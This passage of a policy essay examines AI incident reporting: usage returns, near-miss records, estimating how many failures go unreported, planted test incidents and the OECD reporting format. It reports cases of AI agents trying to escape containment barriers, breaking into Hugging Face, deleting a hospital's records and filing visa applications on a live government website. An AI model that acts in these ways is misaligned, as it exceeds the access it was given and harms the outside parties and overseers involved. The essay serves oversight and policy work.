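Auditors could find missing reports, but even the audits that Illinois will require do not directly cover the duty to report. Researchers also have not agreed on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

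### Counting use and silence

The easiest reform would be to require each developer to report regularly how much its models ran. The report should give the number and length of agent runs for each version of a model, with separate figures for tests, internal work and customers' use. Large developers in California could attach these figures to the summaries about internal use that they must already send to Cal OES. They would object that usage figures are commercially valuable. A regulator could accept ranges, such as 10 to 20 million runs, since an uncertainty of a factor of two matters far less than having no figure. American car-safety regulators have managed without mileage figures, but they can estimate how much people drive.

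A developer with nothing to report should include a signed statement to that effect in its return. At present, an empty file may mean that the developer searched thoroughly and found nothing, that it did not search, or that its lawyers decided nothing met the threshold. A bare "no incidents" would add little, so the developer should state how many logs it searched, what it searched for and how many doubtful cases it decided not to report. A false statement would also be easier to punish than silence, because the regulator would not have to prove that the company knew of a particular incident.

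### Near misses and records

The earlier calculation suggests that lowering the threshold would improve the data most. Under tiered reporting, companies could include near misses in the same regular return as the usage figures. Wei and Heim describe how nuclear regulators handle a large volume of reports by collecting them nationally and passing only those with wider lessons to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state could similarly have AI companies keep full lists of minor events and send it totals by type.

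Any calculation must count near misses separately from actual escapes. A blocked attempt to reach the internet is evidence of both how often models try and how well the barrier works. If a developer reports 1,000 attempts and no escapes, the rate of escapes per attempt is probably below 3 in 1,000, but only if the developer would have noticed an escape. It might not have, because a barrier is only sure to record the attempts it blocks.

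Wei and Heim find a consensus in the research that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Wei and Heim also warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. That would lower c without breaking any reporting rule, because companies cannot report incidents they have no record of.

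To address both problems, GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, and specifying which data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. This would help with detection, since Hugging Face could not immediately tell where the agents that attacked it came from. If agents carried an identifier that their victims could read, every company they attacked could become a source of reports.

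Preserving everything is not practical. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logs of users' conversations raise privacy concerns and that the memory systems of current AI agents may not support an investigation well. Lawmakers could start by requiring developers to preserve records of tests and internal work, where the privacy objection is much weaker because the users are the developer's own staff.

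### A common format

Reports from different countries are easier to combine if they record the same kinds of information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a format for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. They collected 88 possible items from four existing systems and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI's link to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

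The severity scale starts with a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the format can cover near misses. The format also includes a question about how widely people use the system, with answers from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors and countries. But this question is optional, and the answers are too coarse to calculate an incident rate, since a chatbot with 5 million users and one with 500 million could both be in widespread use.

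The OECD's reporting format also makes the date of the incident and the name and version of the system optional. Without them, an analyst often cannot tell whether two reports describe the same event, or whether a failure happened before or after an update. They are optional because anyone can use the format, and a patient harmed by a hospital's software may not know which version it was. Developers do know the version, and the OECD lets authorities make more items mandatory, so a regulator could adopt the format and require developers to give the date, the version and the amount of use.

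Agreeing on a reporting format early would save trouble. Wei and Heim warn against repeating the experience of American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A format can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that if incidents were sorted by a list of AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most would now fall under "other". Categories based on what happened, such as a model entering an outside system, should last longer.

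### Measuring how many failures go unreported

A regulator could measure the capture probability directly by planting test incidents. An outside evaluator would add, say, 100 realistic records of containment failures to a developer's logs without telling the staff who review them. The regulator would hold a sealed list of the planted cases so that it could remove them from its statistics.

Suppose the planted cases vary in severity as real ones do, and 8 of them lead to reports. The best estimate of c is 8%, but with so few reports it could be as low as 4%. To be safe, the authority should use 4%. A million runs without a genuine report would then give a limit of 75 per million instead of 37.5. Confidence in the result also falls from 95% to about 90%, because either of the two estimates could be wrong. The test would still be much better than not knowing c. Its main weakness is that evaluators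 can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

Comparing reports with independent sources avoids this weakness. Suppose that over a year, outside researchers and victims find 30 incidents involving a developer's agents, and the developer reported 12 of them. That suggests a capture probability of 40%. If the developer filed 40 reports in total, there were probably about 100 incidents. The method assumes that the two sides find incidents independently. If both mainly notice the spectacular ones, the capture probability is lower than 40% and the total is higher than 100.

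Such sources already exist. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research, AI companies' disclosures, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI's break-in became public, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that had not been discovered or disclosed. So before July 2026 the capture probability for such events was well below 100%, though nobody can tell how far below.

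A regulator should also collect reports from the businesses closest to users. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. The hospital whose records an agent deleted would most likely complain to the software company that sold the agent. A system that collects reports only from model developers would miss most such complaints.

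Evaluators who work inside a developer, as California's AB 1 proposes, could take a random sample of logs and examine each one fully. If they found no failures in 10,000 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 300 per million. This is a much weaker limit than the 37.5 per million from a million runs, but it does not depend on the developer's willingness to report. If they did find failures, they could check how many the developer had noticed and how many it had reported, which would show whether unreported failures had been missed or had been noticed but not reported. The evaluators must choose the sample themselves. OpenAI chose the period that outside investigators could examine after the Hugging Face attack, and a rate from such a sample would apply only to that period.

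This kind of checking fits the purpose of SB 53 as Singer and colleagues describe it in *Trust but Verify*, their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In their description, companies choose how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check it. Singer and colleagues argue that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The law already relies on companies to report incidents, but most of the checking is missing. Cal OES will also have to choose which reports to follow up. It would learn little about minor incidents if it investigated only the reports that looked most serious, so it should also investigate a random sample of the minor ones.

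### What reports can do without a rate

A single report can refute a safety claim. If a developer says its test agents cannot reach the internet, one confirmed case of an agent doing so disproves the claim, no matter how many runs there were or how many other cases went unreported.

Reports can also refute a claim about a rate. Suppose a developer says that its agents escape less than once per million runs, but reports ten separate escapes in a million runs. The true rate is then at least 5.4 per million with 95% confidence, and any unreported escapes would make it higher. Incomplete reports can show that a system is more dangerous than its developer claims, but not that it is as safe as claimed. To make this calculation, a regulator needs only the reports and the number of runs, which is another reason to require exposure returns.

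Some benefits of reporting do not depend on numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a reporting system can reveal sources of risk that regulators had not thought to list. This works only if the threshold covers unforeseen kinds of incident, which is an argument for adding a general category to SB 53's four descriptions. A duty to report may also change how companies behave. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general were followed by an average fall of 10.1% in identity theft complaints, possibly because companies became more careful.

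Other developers can learn from one well-described case. Anthropic's model filed visa applications on a live government website in May and August 2026, according to Hoefer, but the company disclosed them only in October. If other developers had read a description of the first ones in May, those that test agents on copies of real websites could have checked what their own agents do when the copy is down.
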